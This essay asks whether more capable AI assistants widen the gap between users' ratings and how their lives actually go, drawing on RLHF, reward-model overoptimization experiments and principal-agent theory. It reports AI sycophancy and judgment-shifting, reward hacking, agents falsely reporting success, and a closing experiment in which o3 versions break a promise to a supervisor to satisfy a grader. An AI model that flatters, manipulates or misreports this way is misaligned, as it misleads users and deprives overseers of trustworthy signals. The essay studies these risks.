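# Do more persuasive AI assistants widen the gap between reported and real satisfaction?

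## The claim and the terms it depends on

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are conversational programs built on large language models, which learn to produce text from very large amounts of it. Companies shape their assistants' behaviour partly through human approval. People compare answers or press a thumbs-up button, and training makes the kind of answer they approve of more common. An assistant can earn approval by being useful or by making people think an answer is better than it is. Some AI safety researchers argue that as assistants become more capable, persuading users gets easier more quickly than helping them does, and that what users say about their assistants will therefore diverge from how those users are actually doing.

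In an invented but ordinary case, a bookkeeper who is fed up with her manager asks an assistant whether to leave her job. The assistant takes her side, tells her her instincts are sound and helps her write the resignation letter. She feels relieved and gives the conversation a thumbs-up. Six months later she has a similar job under a similar manager, and her score on a questionnaire about her life is the same as before. Questions like hers are common. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study by Claude's maker, Anthropic, classified about 6% of the conversations it sampled as requests for personal guidance, and 26% of those concerned work and careers. One of its examples of a bad answer is telling someone that quitting tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call".

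The bookkeeper's thumbs-up is **reported satisfaction**, which is what users say about an assistant, or about how it has served them, when asked through a rating, preference vote or survey. Her six months concern **real satisfaction**, which is how well the user's life goes on measures that the conversation does not directly affect, such as later outcomes, wellbeing scales completed away from the assistant, and the user's own later, informed judgment. **The gap** is reported satisfaction minus real satisfaction, once both are on a common scale.

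Her case looks like a gap, but one case is weak evidence. She may have had sound advice and bad luck. Her old job may have been about to get much worse, in which case she gained even if she ended up no better off than before. To know how well the assistant served her, we would need to know how she would have fared without it, and Anthropic concedes that transcripts cannot show this. Measuring the gap requires many users and something to compare them with.

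**Judgment-shifting** means raising a user's reported satisfaction by changing how she judges, without improving what she is judging. Some gaps between reported and real satisfaction have other causes. **Hollow satisfaction** is the part of reported satisfaction that judgment-shifting produces. Sycophancy, which means agreeing with or affirming users whether or not the facts warrant it, is the best-known way to produce hollow satisfaction, but a confident tone or a well-placed omission can also produce it.

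### How ratings become a training target

A language model first learns from text. Post-training, the next stage, uses ratings to shape how the model behaves in conversation.

1. People judge answers. They see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, or they press thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer.
2. Developers fit a reward model to these judgments. This is a separate model that predicts which answer people will prefer and can then score answers that nobody has read.
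3. In reinforcement learning, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers often add a penalty on KL divergence, a measure (in nats) of how far the model's behaviour has moved from its starting point.
4. Before release, the company gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with those of users who still have the old one. This is an A/B test.

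For paired comparisons, the standard reward model gives each answer a number *r* and sets the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B at 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))). Training adjusts the numbers until these probabilities fit people's votes. The formula doesn't include people's reasons for preferring an answer, so warm answers score well if warmth wins votes, and correct answers score well if people notice that they are correct.

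OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a pipeline of this kind for ChatGPT. The company combines several reward signals in training, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. Its A/B tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. User approval therefore affects both training and the decision to release a model. A company that didn't train on ratings would still select for reported satisfaction if it used such tests to choose between candidate models.

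It matters whose judgments these are. Paid annotators follow written guidelines and mostly judge answers to other people's questions, while users volunteer judgments of answers about their own lives. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that annotators' votes capture what researchers wrote into the guidelines and miss what the public wants. At Meta, they built a reward model on the heart emoji that users of the company's chatbot can attach to a message. Users attach one to roughly 0.1% of messages, often to close a conversation on a warm note. The team justified the choice partly by showing that users who gave more hearts were more likely to keep using the product, but this doesn't show whether the product improved their lives.

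Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, note that user feedback appeals to companies because it costs nothing, fits commercial interests and allows personalization. They also note that a model can game it because people like validation, rate before the consequences arrive and cannot see everything the assistant did. An annotator might have marked down the bookkeeper's conversation because the assistant never asked about her savings, but would never learn how the six months went. Users like her do learn the outcome, but long after they have given their rating.

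Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people make it a target. Researchers who study this in AI distinguish a proxy score, which training pushes up, from a gold score, which stands for what the developers want. Overoptimization means pushing the proxy score so far that the gold score stalls or falls, and experimenters have plotted this effect. Goodhart's law is a reason to expect some gap, but it doesn't show how large the gap is or whether better models make it larger.

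### The argument in four premises

An early statement of the argument is Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), a widely read essay by an AI alignment researcher. Christiano contrasts goals that are easy to measure with goals that are hard to measure, and one of the pairs is improving someone's reported life satisfaction versus actually helping that person live a good life. Easy-to-measure goals are already easier to pursue. Machine learning, in Christiano's view, will increase that advantage, because it allows trial and error over a huge number of strategies. Applied to assistants, the argument needs four premises:

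1. Developers optimize assistants for reported satisfaction.
2. An assistant can raise reports either by improving users' lives or by judgment-shifting.
3. Capability lowers the cost of judgment-shifting faster than it lowers the cost of improving lives.
4. Detection does not keep pace. Detection here means that users, rivals, reviewers or regulators notice hollow satisfaction and discount or punish it.

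Companies' own accounts of their training support a weaker version of the premise about developers, in which reported satisfaction is one target among several. Outsiders do not know how much weight each target gets. For example, to reduce sycophancy in relationship advice, Anthropic had a separate copy of Claude grade answers against the company's constitution, a document that sets out how the model should behave. Users' ratings did not decide the grade.

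It is hard to deny that reported satisfaction could rise either because an assistant helps users more or because it shifts their judgment of the help. We can only find out whether training actually teaches models to shift users' judgment by training models on approval and examining what they learn.

The argument depends most on the premise that a good appearance is easier to produce than a good outcome. Christiano gives his reason for it in a passage that the researcher Carl Shulman quoted in the discussion below the essay. He imagines an AI whose goal is to make its sensors show good things happening, and points out that far fewer constraints apply to what reaches the sensors than to the world itself. In the bookkeeper's case, the assistant writes all of the few hundred words on which her opinion of a conversation depends, but her next six months depend on employers, money, health and her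 own habits.

This is a good reason to think that shifting people's judgment is easy, but a much weaker reason to think that, as models improve, it gets easier faster than real help does. Flattery takes very little intelligence, and a weak model can already tell people that they are right. If pleasing people was already about as easy as it could be some years ago, further capability can make it only slightly easier but can make real help much easier, and the gap could shrink. Testing the claim therefore requires comparing how steeply a model's persuasive effect and its benefit to users' lives rise with capability. Experimenters measure persuasive effect as the difference in mean opinion between people the model tried to persuade and a control group. How the benefit rises gets far less study.

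The main counterargument is that the premise about detection is wrong because users and markets eventually find out. In the same discussion, Shulman expected people with fairly well-aligned AI to use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo much of the manipulation by click-maximizing platforms. More capable AI would then help with detection too. Cold Takes' *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* offers a bleaker analogy, in which a rich eight-year-old has to hire an adult to run everything and may pick a "Sycophant" who does whatever keeps the child happy. The child finds out after growing up, but the money may be gone by then.

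Evidence on which picture is closer to the truth comes from trials that follow users over weeks, the economics of markets with poorly informed buyers, and the history of deployed products. An assistant's advice may be what economists call a credence good, a product whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people adopted an AI's moral advice less often when it came with bad justifications, so users have some protection. But we would expect a more persuasive assistant to give better-sounding justifications, which may weaken that protection.

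### Three claims that need different evidence

Whether more persuasive assistants widen the gap is a question about capability alone. Discussions often conflate the claim that capability widens the gap with the claims that the gap exists and that optimization widens it. Evidence for the latter two does not settle the question.

Ratings of conversations with Claude offer suggestive evidence that a gap exists. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a classifier to search more than 500,000 rated conversations for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Users gave those conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were also above average where users had visibly adopted false beliefs, but well below average where they had acted on the assistant's words in ways at odds with their own values, often with signs of regret. This is what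 one would expect if people mark down the harm they notice and miss the rest. But most of the flagged conversations showed only a potential for harm, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better answer.

In Meta's experiment on optimization, Han and colleagues trained three versions of one Llama model that differed only in how much weight the training put on predicted hearts, then tested all three on live users. Moderate weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and lowered the helpfulness score by 4%. With the heaviest weight, hearts rose by 28%, helpfulness fell by 16%, and the model began saying goodbye for no reason. The helpfulness score came from a reward model that Meta had fitted to annotators' votes, so strictly the experiment shows one measure of approval rising as another fell, and neither measures real satisfaction. By contrast, when Sharma and colleagues used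 a standard reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts, there was little change in the share of answers that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, for instance by making a value judgment on the user's behalf. The harm from optimization evidently depends on which answers the reward model has learned to score highly.

Neither result tests the effect of capability, because the assistant stayed the same size throughout. A direct test would hold the reward signal fixed and vary the model. Williams and colleagues predict, but do not show, that stronger optimization methods would make manipulation more effective. Trends over time are weak evidence because many things change at once. Sharma and colleagues found that potentially harmful conversations made up a growing share of rated Claude data between late 2024 and late 2025, while the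 models were improving. However, they note that better models draw fewer complaints about plain failures, which by itself would raise the share of everything else.

If only optimization mattered, a developer could reduce the weight on approval once, as Meta could by choosing its moderate version. But if capability matters, a weight that was safe for one generation of models may not be safe for the next.

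### Why real satisfaction is hard to measure

Wellbeing scales, the obvious instrument, are also self-reports. *What we talk about when we talk about life satisfaction* reproduces a standard one, which asks people how far they agree with statements such as "I am satisfied with my life" and "The conditions of my life are excellent". If a conversation can influence a thumbs-up, it can also influence these answers. Asking people later, and away from the assistant, reduces this influence but doesn't remove it.

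It is hard to decide how much later that should be. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, ran a trial with 2,302 people in the UK and found that 75% of those who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes followed its advice, with no improvement in their wellbeing. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, participants last answered questions about their wellbeing two weeks after the conversation. For a decision like the bookkeeper's, two weeks may be far too soon.

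*Heads or Tails*, a study by the economist Steven Levitt (2016), followed people for six months, though it used a virtual coin toss rather than an AI assistant. Levitt invited undecided people to let the coin decide for them, and 2,186 of the tosses were about quitting a job. Because the coin was random, he could separate the effect of making a change from differences between people who make changes and people who don't. On important decisions, making a change had no clear effect on happiness at two months, but at six months it raised happiness by about a standard deviation. The effect of quitting a job was also large and significant at six months. The participants were volunteers, many of them fans of Levitt's popular work, and far fewer answered at six months than at two. Happiness was again self-reported, though Levitt also surveyed a friend or relative if the participant had named one.

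If a coin toss that comes up "quit" can make undecided people happier, then an assistant that tells them to quit is not necessarily harming them, even if it does so only to please them. Counting sycophantic answers therefore can't replace measuring what happens to people. More generally, persuasion can benefit the person persuaded. Someone whom an assistant talks out of a false belief, or into seeing a doctor, judges differently afterwards and is better off. This is not judgment-shifting as defined above, because the thing the person is judging has improved.

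Some cases are hard to judge under any definition. Suppose the assistant had persuaded the bookkeeper to stay in her job and want less from work, and a year later she scored higher on every scale. Her circumstances would be the same, but her standards would be lower. Her scores alone could not show whether she had grown wiser or just given up on something better. Normally we would ask her, but the assistant has changed the judgment she would use to answer.

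## A simple model of when the gap grows

Even if someone could settle such hard cases and put a single number on how well a user's life is going, it would still be unclear how more capable assistants affect the gap, because capability makes both ways of getting a good rating easier. A small model helps separate the changes that affect the gap from those that don't. The model is only an illustration, since nobody has fitted it to data and its units are arbitrary.

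An assistant produces an amount *w* of real improvement in a user's life and an amount *m* of judgment-shifting. Their costs depend on two numbers, c_w and c_m, and each extra unit costs more than the one before. Total effort is fixed at B:

(c_w·w² + c_m·m²) / 2 = B

B could stand for the computing power in a training run, or for the few hundred words that a user is willing to read. Users notice some of the judgment-shifting and discount it. The share they discount is the detection rate, δ, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Real satisfaction is *w* and reported satisfaction is *w* + (1−δ)*m*, so the gap is (1−δ)*m*. Training on reports pushes the assistant toward the mix that maximizes reported satisfaction, whether or not the assistant has anything like an intention to mislead.

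At the best mix, one more point of reported satisfaction costs the same by either route, since otherwise moving effort from one to the other would raise the total. Through real help the extra point costs c_w·*w*, and through judgment-shifting it costs c_m·*m*/(1−δ). Setting both equal to a common value λ gives

*w* = λ / c_w and *m* = λ(1−δ) / c_m

and substituting these into the budget gives

λ = √( 2B / (1/c_w + (1−δ)²/c_m) )

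The table works through five cases with B = 1.

| Case | δ | c_w | c_m | Real satisfaction | Gap | Reported satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Both costs halve | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| Judgment-shifting gets cheaper faster | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.15 | 2.31 | 3.46 |
| Only real help gets cheaper | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 2.53 | 0.63 | 3.16 |
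| Judgment-shifting gets cheaper faster, but users detect most of it | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.92 | 0.15 | 2.08 |

When both costs halve, the gap grows by 41%, even though the ratio between them stays the same. The assistant gives more real help and also shifts the user's judgment more, so she is better off but her ratings are further from the truth. Doubling B would have the same effect, so in this model an assistant that has become better at everything is indistinguishable from one that its developers optimized harder.

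If judgment-shifting gets easier still, users lose some of the benefit. With c_w at 0.5, cutting c_m from 0.5 to 0.25 lowers real satisfaction from 1.41 to 1.15, because effort moves from real help to judgment-shifting. If only real help gets easier, the gap shrinks to 0.63, but reported satisfaction is 3.16, against 3.46 when judgment-shifting gets easier faster than real help does. A company that chose between those two versions by reported satisfaction in an A/B test would release the second, which gives users less than half as much real satisfaction (1.15 against 2.53).

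Strong detection reverses this result. When users discount 80% of judgment-shifting, the gap falls from 2.31 to 0.15 at the same costs. Real satisfaction reaches 1.92, close to the 2.00 it would reach if the whole budget went into real help.

### How much cheaper judgment-shifting has to get

The gap can grow even when c_m falls more slowly than c_w, so the premise that judgment-shifting gets easier at a faster rate than real help is stronger than the conclusion needs. At the starting point, where half of reported satisfaction is hollow, the gap grows if c_m falls at more than a third of the percentage rate at which c_w falls. This threshold is higher when less of reported satisfaction is hollow, but it never exceeds one half. The premise does matter for how much of reported satisfaction is hollow, because the gap divided by real satisfaction equals (1−δ)²·c_w/c_m. That ratio stays the same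 if c_m and c_w fall by the same percentage.

However, the model lets reports rise without limit, while real rating scales have a maximum, such as 100% for a thumbs-up rate. Suppose an assistant can reach the maximum with effort to spare, and training settles on the way of staying there that takes the least effort. The gap is then a fixed share of the maximum score, determined only by δ and the effort that judgment-shifting takes relative to real improvement. If both become easier by the same proportion, the gap stays the same. It widens only if judgment-shifting becomes easier faster or detection weakens. The premise therefore matters again for any measure on which assistants already score near the maximum.

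The model also assumes a fixed budget. This suits a single conversation, where reassurance takes up words that could have gone to asking about savings. It suits a decade of investment less well, because companies spend more on training when it is more profitable. If effort can vary and δ is 0, the assistant maximizes *w* + *m* minus the costs, which gives *w* = 1/c_w and *m* = 1/c_m. The gap is 1/c_m, so it grows whenever judgment-shifting gets cheaper, however quickly real help improves. When only real help gets cheaper, real satisfaction rises to 4 and the gap stays at 1, instead of shrinking to 0.63 as it does with a fixed budget.

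*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) models an extreme version of this case. A personal AI agent chooses a hidden level of effort at a quadratic cost, then reports whether it succeeded. The report is accurate if someone verifies the outcome. Otherwise, a false report carries no penalty, so any bonus for success makes "success" the agent's best report whatever happened.

### If capability also weakens detection

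So far δ has stayed fixed while costs changed. But users might also find it harder to detect when a more capable assistant is shifting their judgment, which would lower δ. With costs held at 0.5 and 0.25, lowering δ from 0.8 to 0.5 raises the gap from 0.15 to 0.82, more than fivefold. The effect is so large because (1−δ) enters the model twice. Weaker detection makes judgment-shifting more rewarding, so the assistant does more of it, and users also discount less of what it does.

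By the same arithmetic, if c_m falls to a quarter of its old value, users have to halve the share that gets past them just to keep the gap from growing. They could do this by catching 90% instead of 80%, for instance.

### Results from published theory

Economists have studied a close relative of this model for decades as the principal-agent problem, in which a principal pays an agent whose work is only partly visible. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) consider an agent with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. One of their examples is paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and good writing in favour of whatever the test covered. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a ninth-grade teacher in South Carolina who passed test answers to her geography classes to improve her own performance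 rating. Passing on answers is almost pure judgment-shifting, and it takes far less effort than teaching.

In their model, the agent chooses how much effort to put into each task, and pay rises linearly with noisy measures of performance. The best bonus on the measurable task is smaller when the tasks compete for the agent's effort, and larger when effort on one task makes the other easier. In their starkest result, a building contractor's job includes something essential that nobody can measure, such as attention to detail. The best contract then pays a flat wage with no bonus, because any bonus would draw all of the contractor's attention to the measured part. This result assumes that both parts of the job draw on the same pool of attention, and that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus.

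For assistants, this is a reason to put little weight on ratings when they miss something essential. But the assumption about unpaid work does not carry over easily. A language model trained only on text has no pride in its work to motivate it, so developers who reduce the weight on approval need another training signal, such as checks on whether answers are correct.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the multitask model to AI. It assumes that quality has more dimensions than an evaluation covers, that the agent has limited resources, and that the agent's behaviour responds to the evaluation. It proves that the agent then never puts more effort into the uncovered dimensions than the developer would want, and typically puts in less. The agent can also put too much effort into a covered dimension. For example, if raters struggle to tell a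 correct but uncomfortable answer from a wrong but pleasing one, the reward model gives pleasantness too much weight.

None of this shows that distortion grows with capability. Wang and Huang only conjecture that it does. They assume that more capable agents produce more complex work, which a given evaluation captures less well. Past some threshold, an agent would benefit from making its work harder to evaluate, and further gains in capability could leave the developer worse off. In terms of the simple model, δ would fall as the costs fall. Wang and Huang acknowledge that their assumption is debatable and their analysis is partial.

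They do prove a related result about tools. Because tools interact in pairs, the share of possible failures that evaluation covers shrinks toward zero as tools are added, unless spending on evaluation grows with the square of the number of tools. They infer that distortion also grows, but their earlier theorem shows only that distortion exists, not that it increases as coverage falls. Users might also care little about the interactions that evaluation misses.

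*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a more drastic result. In its model, a person cares about several features of the world, a robot's objective includes only some of them, and a resource limit forces trade-offs between them. If the optimization converges, every omitted feature ends up at its minimum. The paper also gives exact conditions under which optimizing any incomplete objective eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level. Roughly, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad for the person, and at least one omitted feature must be able to fall very low.

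The paper's example is a recommendation system whose designers care equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community wellbeing. The squares of the four amounts can sum to at most 100. An even split gives 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the system optimizes only revenue and engagement, it ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1, though the total can rise before it falls. In the simple model, by contrast, an assistant can waste effort but cannot harm anyone, so *w* never drops below zero. If flattery leads people into decisions that hurt them, and they do not connect the harm with the assistant, the true gap is larger than (1−δ)*m*.

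Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe a remedy. A person can secure steady improvement by regularly revising the robot's objective to cover what matters most at the moment, as long as the robot wastes nothing and does not change the world faster than people can respond. But the person in their model sees the state of the world accurately and always judges it by the same standard. Judgment-shifting undermines that ability, so periodic correction by users is a weaker safeguard for assistants than the theorem implies.

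*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption of a fixed standard. In its framework, an AI's actions can change a person's "cognitive state", which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the person evaluates each step from their current state. In one example, a system can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob hates the first push and scores it at −100, but once converted he scores every further one at +100. The sum of his scores becomes positive at the third push, so a system that maximizes that sum converts him if it plans that far ahead.

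Carroll and colleagues generalize the example to cases with two possible states, where the second is permanent. If the best average score available after the change exceeds the best available without it, a system that plans far enough ahead always has an incentive to cause the change. The theorem assumes that actions have certain effects and that scores come from the person's current state. It concerns only the planning horizon, which is one part of capability, and a longer horizon can also help. A system that looks one step ahead serves clickbait, while one that looks further accounts for the trust it would lose by disappointing users. Whether foresight widens the gap therefore depends on whether users detect the harm and reflect it in their later scores.

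The framework also shows why the bookkeeper whom an assistant persuades to want less from work is a difficult case. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose, such as satisfying the person's initial preferences or her final ones. Each objective either rewards questionable influence in some case or is so cautious that the AI often does nothing. They liken standard training on human comparisons to maximizing the person's final judgment, which leaves the AI most free to influence her. The most cautious objective allows influence only if every version of the person would prefer the result to having no AI at all. An assistant following this rule would not change the bookkeeper's ambitions if her earlier, ambitious self and her later, contented self disagreed about the result.

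### Which cost is likely to fall faster

Theory of this kind shows what follows from a change in relative costs, but not which way they will change. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) makes the same point about people who can either game a test or actually improve. In its model, the relative cost and effectiveness of the two options determine the overall pattern of behaviour, and moving the pass mark changes only which people choose each option.

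The case for judgment-shifting starts from the fact that an assistant controls its own words but not the health, money and other people a user's life depends on. *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) puts this idea in economic terms. It divides the economy into an intelligence sector and a physical one and treats them as complements, so adding more of one without the other brings diminishing returns. For example, better teaching materials still need a teacher and a workable classroom, and better triage helps a clinic only up to the number of patients it can treat. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a similar point about the "marginal returns to intelligence" in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), where he compares the problem to an air force that hires more pilots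 when it has run out of planes. If this is right, c_w falls quickly at first and then levels off.

Feedback also favours shifting users' judgment. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano contrasts persuading someone to vote for a candidate with helping them work out whether they should. Trial and error works for the first task but is much less useful for the second, because nobody observes the right answer soon enough to learn from it. An assistant that learns from immediate ratings is in a similar position.

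But greater capability also brings better diagnosis and tutoring and more finished work. Kording and Marinescu's bottleneck matters less for these than it first appears, because much of what people want from an assistant is words or code. An assistant can give real help, such as a program that runs or a letter that gets a refund, without doing anything physical. Kording and Marinescu note that 60% of workers could work remotely at the height of the pandemic, which suggests that many tasks need no physical presence. And since weak models could already flatter easily, c_m may have little room left to fall.

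*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* identifies the contestable step in Christiano's argument, which is the assumption that easy-to-measure goals have a much larger advantage in machine learning than in human institutions. The critic doubts that this is likely enough to worry about.

Real help also has the advantage that it can last. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) models people who face a series of assessments and can either improve or game each one. Because some of an improvement carries over to the next assessment, the effective effort it takes is (1 − βγ) times the one-off effort, where β and γ are numbers below 1 that reflect how far ahead people look and how much of the improvement they keep. If both are 0.9, improving can take about five times as much effort as gaming, and a well-designed series of tests may still induce people to improve. Similarly, an assistant that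 taught the bookkeeper to negotiate could get good ratings from her for years, whereas flattery would have to be repeated each time. But this favors real help only if training credits the assistant with later ratings. If the assistant learns from one thumbs-up at a time, it gets the same credit for a lasting benefit as for a passing one.

Using a single cost of judgment-shifting, c_m, is also a simplification. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) tested leading models on five tasks and found almost no relation between their rankings on one task and on another. When manipulation involved misrepresenting future actions, it depended mostly on the reward for manipulating and on how much users let pass, which resemble the (1−δ) term. When it involved distorting facts, it depended most on difficulty, which is closer to c_m. According to *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026),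 only some persuasion tests rank models much as general capability tests do, so capability probably lowers only some versions of c_m.

Some skills lower both costs. To advise the bookkeeper well, an assistant has to work out what she fears and what she hasn't mentioned, and it could use the same understanding to tell her what she wants to hear. This kind of progress resembles the case in which both costs halve. She gets better help, but the gap still widens unless ratings are already near their maximum.

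These arguments suggest that the answer probably depends on the task. When the user asks for text or code that she can test, capability lowers c_w directly and δ is high, so the gap should stay small or shrink. The benefit of personal advice depends on things outside the conversation, and the user rates the advice before she can check whether it helped. If more persuasive assistants do widen the gap, the effect should appear first in personal advice.

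## Experiments on optimizing against a learned reward model

Under the cost model, optimization finds whatever raises a score most easily, even if this does nothing for the people whose satisfaction the score is meant to measure. Researchers can test this assumption if they have a gold score to compare with the proxy throughout training, but human judges are too expensive to consult that often. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used another model in place of the human judges. They worked at OpenAI with GPT-3 models, which are now very old, but many later experiments on overoptimization copy their method.

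### How the experiment worked

Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a reward model that OpenAI had earlier trained on real people's comparisons. It had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers usually counted to measure a model's size), and its score served as the gold score. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the winner. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels and used these models' scores as the proxy scores. Each proxy model therefore learned from the gold model's choices, as a company's reward model learns from people's votes.

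The researchers optimized against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers to a prompt and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. A larger n selects more strongly for high proxy scores, but the model stays the same. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The model being optimized, called the policy, had 1.2 billion parameters in most of these runs.

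One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of ten answers, the one with the highest score from a 12-million-parameter proxy reward model was "A sponge". Out of a hundred, it was a statement that a tornado is a swirling cloud of air. The tornado answer's proxy score was almost four times as high (0.90 against 0.23), but its gold score was far lower (−0.34 against 0.48). Scores on single prompts are erratic, but when averaged over many prompts, the gold score rose smoothly, levelled off and then fell as the number of answers grew, while the proxy score kept rising.

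### The two laws and their peaks

Gao and colleagues found that the curves become simple when they are drawn against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original one. With the original policy's average gold score set to zero, the gold score R follows

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Here α describes the initial gain from each step away from the original policy, and β describes how quickly that gain falls. Both depend on the proxy and the method.

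The slope of the best-of-n law is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold score is β·e^(α/β − 1). The gold score falls back to its starting level at twice the peak distance under best-of-n and at about 2.7 times under reinforcement learning. Optimizing past that point leaves the policy worse than it was before optimization. Gao and colleagues point out that the reinforcement learning formula cannot be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

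For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on n: KL = log n − (n−1)/n. The table uses illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, and assumes that the proxy score rises by 1 for each unit of d. (In the experiments it rose roughly in line with d.)

| Answers to choose from (n) | KL (nats) | d | Proxy score | Gold score | Proxy minus gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 1.18 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
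| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 2.43 | 0.95 | 1.48 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 0.66 | 2.50 |

Choosing from 60,000 answers instead of 148 takes about 400 times as much work and loses a third of the improvement in the gold score. The proxy score rises by more than half, so anyone who watched only that score would think the extra work had helped. The gap between the two scores grows from the start, well before the gold score peaks. An assistant can therefore improve while its proxy score increasingly exaggerates the improvement.

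Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n law after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and the law then predicted the gold scores for up to 60,000. They also tested the usual penalty on KL divergence, which worked like stopping training early. At any given distance from the original policy, the gold score was no higher with the penalty than without it, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

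The same rise and fall in quality appears when there is no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied three methods that train a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the best known of which is direct preference optimization (DPO). Their models summarized Reddit posts, and GPT-4 judged the summaries against ones in the dataset. Loosening the limit on divergence first improved the summaries and then made them worse. With loose limits, the best results came after only a quarter of the training data. Gao's law for reinforcement learning fitted GPT-4's verdicts well, but a quadratic in d fitted them about as well.

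### Why the scores come apart

Gao and colleagues interpret their curves using David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification of Goodhart effects as regressional, extremal, causal or adversarial.

**Regressional** effects come from noise. Suppose the proxy score is the sum of an answer's true quality X and an unrelated error Z. Answers with very high proxy scores tend to be good, but they also tend to have lucky errors. If X and Z are independent and normally distributed, the expected gain in gold score per unit of proxy gain is

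Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

When quality and error have equal variance, half of any gain in the proxy is real. If the error variance triples, the real share falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The absolute gap between the proxy gain and the real gain also grows, because a noisier proxy produces higher top scores. Picking the best of about 25 answers raises the proxy by about two of its standard deviations. With both variances at 1, the proxy rises by 2.8, of which 1.4 is real. With an error variance of 3, it rises by 4, of which 1 is real.

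If a more capable assistant's answers vary more in how convincing they are, and raters can't separate this from quality, Var(Z) goes up. If they vary more in how much they help, Var(X) goes up. If both variances triple, half of the gain is still real, but the gap grows by about 73%, much as the gap in the cost model grows when both costs halve.

Under these assumptions, selecting harder on the proxy always raises the gold score at least a little, so noise of this kind can't explain why the gold score eventually falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to **extremal** effects, which occur when optimization pushes answers outside the range the reward model was trained on. For instance, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length even when answers are far too long. They interpret α as mainly reflecting noise and β as mainly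 reflecting extremal effects.

**Causal** effects arise when a feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Informative answers may be long because they contain a lot of information, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. The needless goodbyes of Meta's chatbot are probably another example, since warm conversations often end with a goodbye, but the goodbye doesn't make them better.

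The errors in people's ratings may also be related to quality in a way the formula rules out. For example, an answer that leaves out bad news can be both worse and more pleasing. If the most pleasing answers are bad enough, selection lowers quality from the first step. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports some cases in which best-of-n selection lowered the gold score from the start.

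**Adversarial** effects occur when the policy actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues did not expect any, because their models were too weak for such strategies, but warned that their laws might break down once models became strong enough.

That reason for leaving adversarial effects aside no longer holds. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained copies of each version on one of two sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a company leadership that wants honesty, and the other reversed the two. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. Copies of the late version broke the promise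 87% of the time when the grader in their documents rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it rewarded honesty. Copies of the early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

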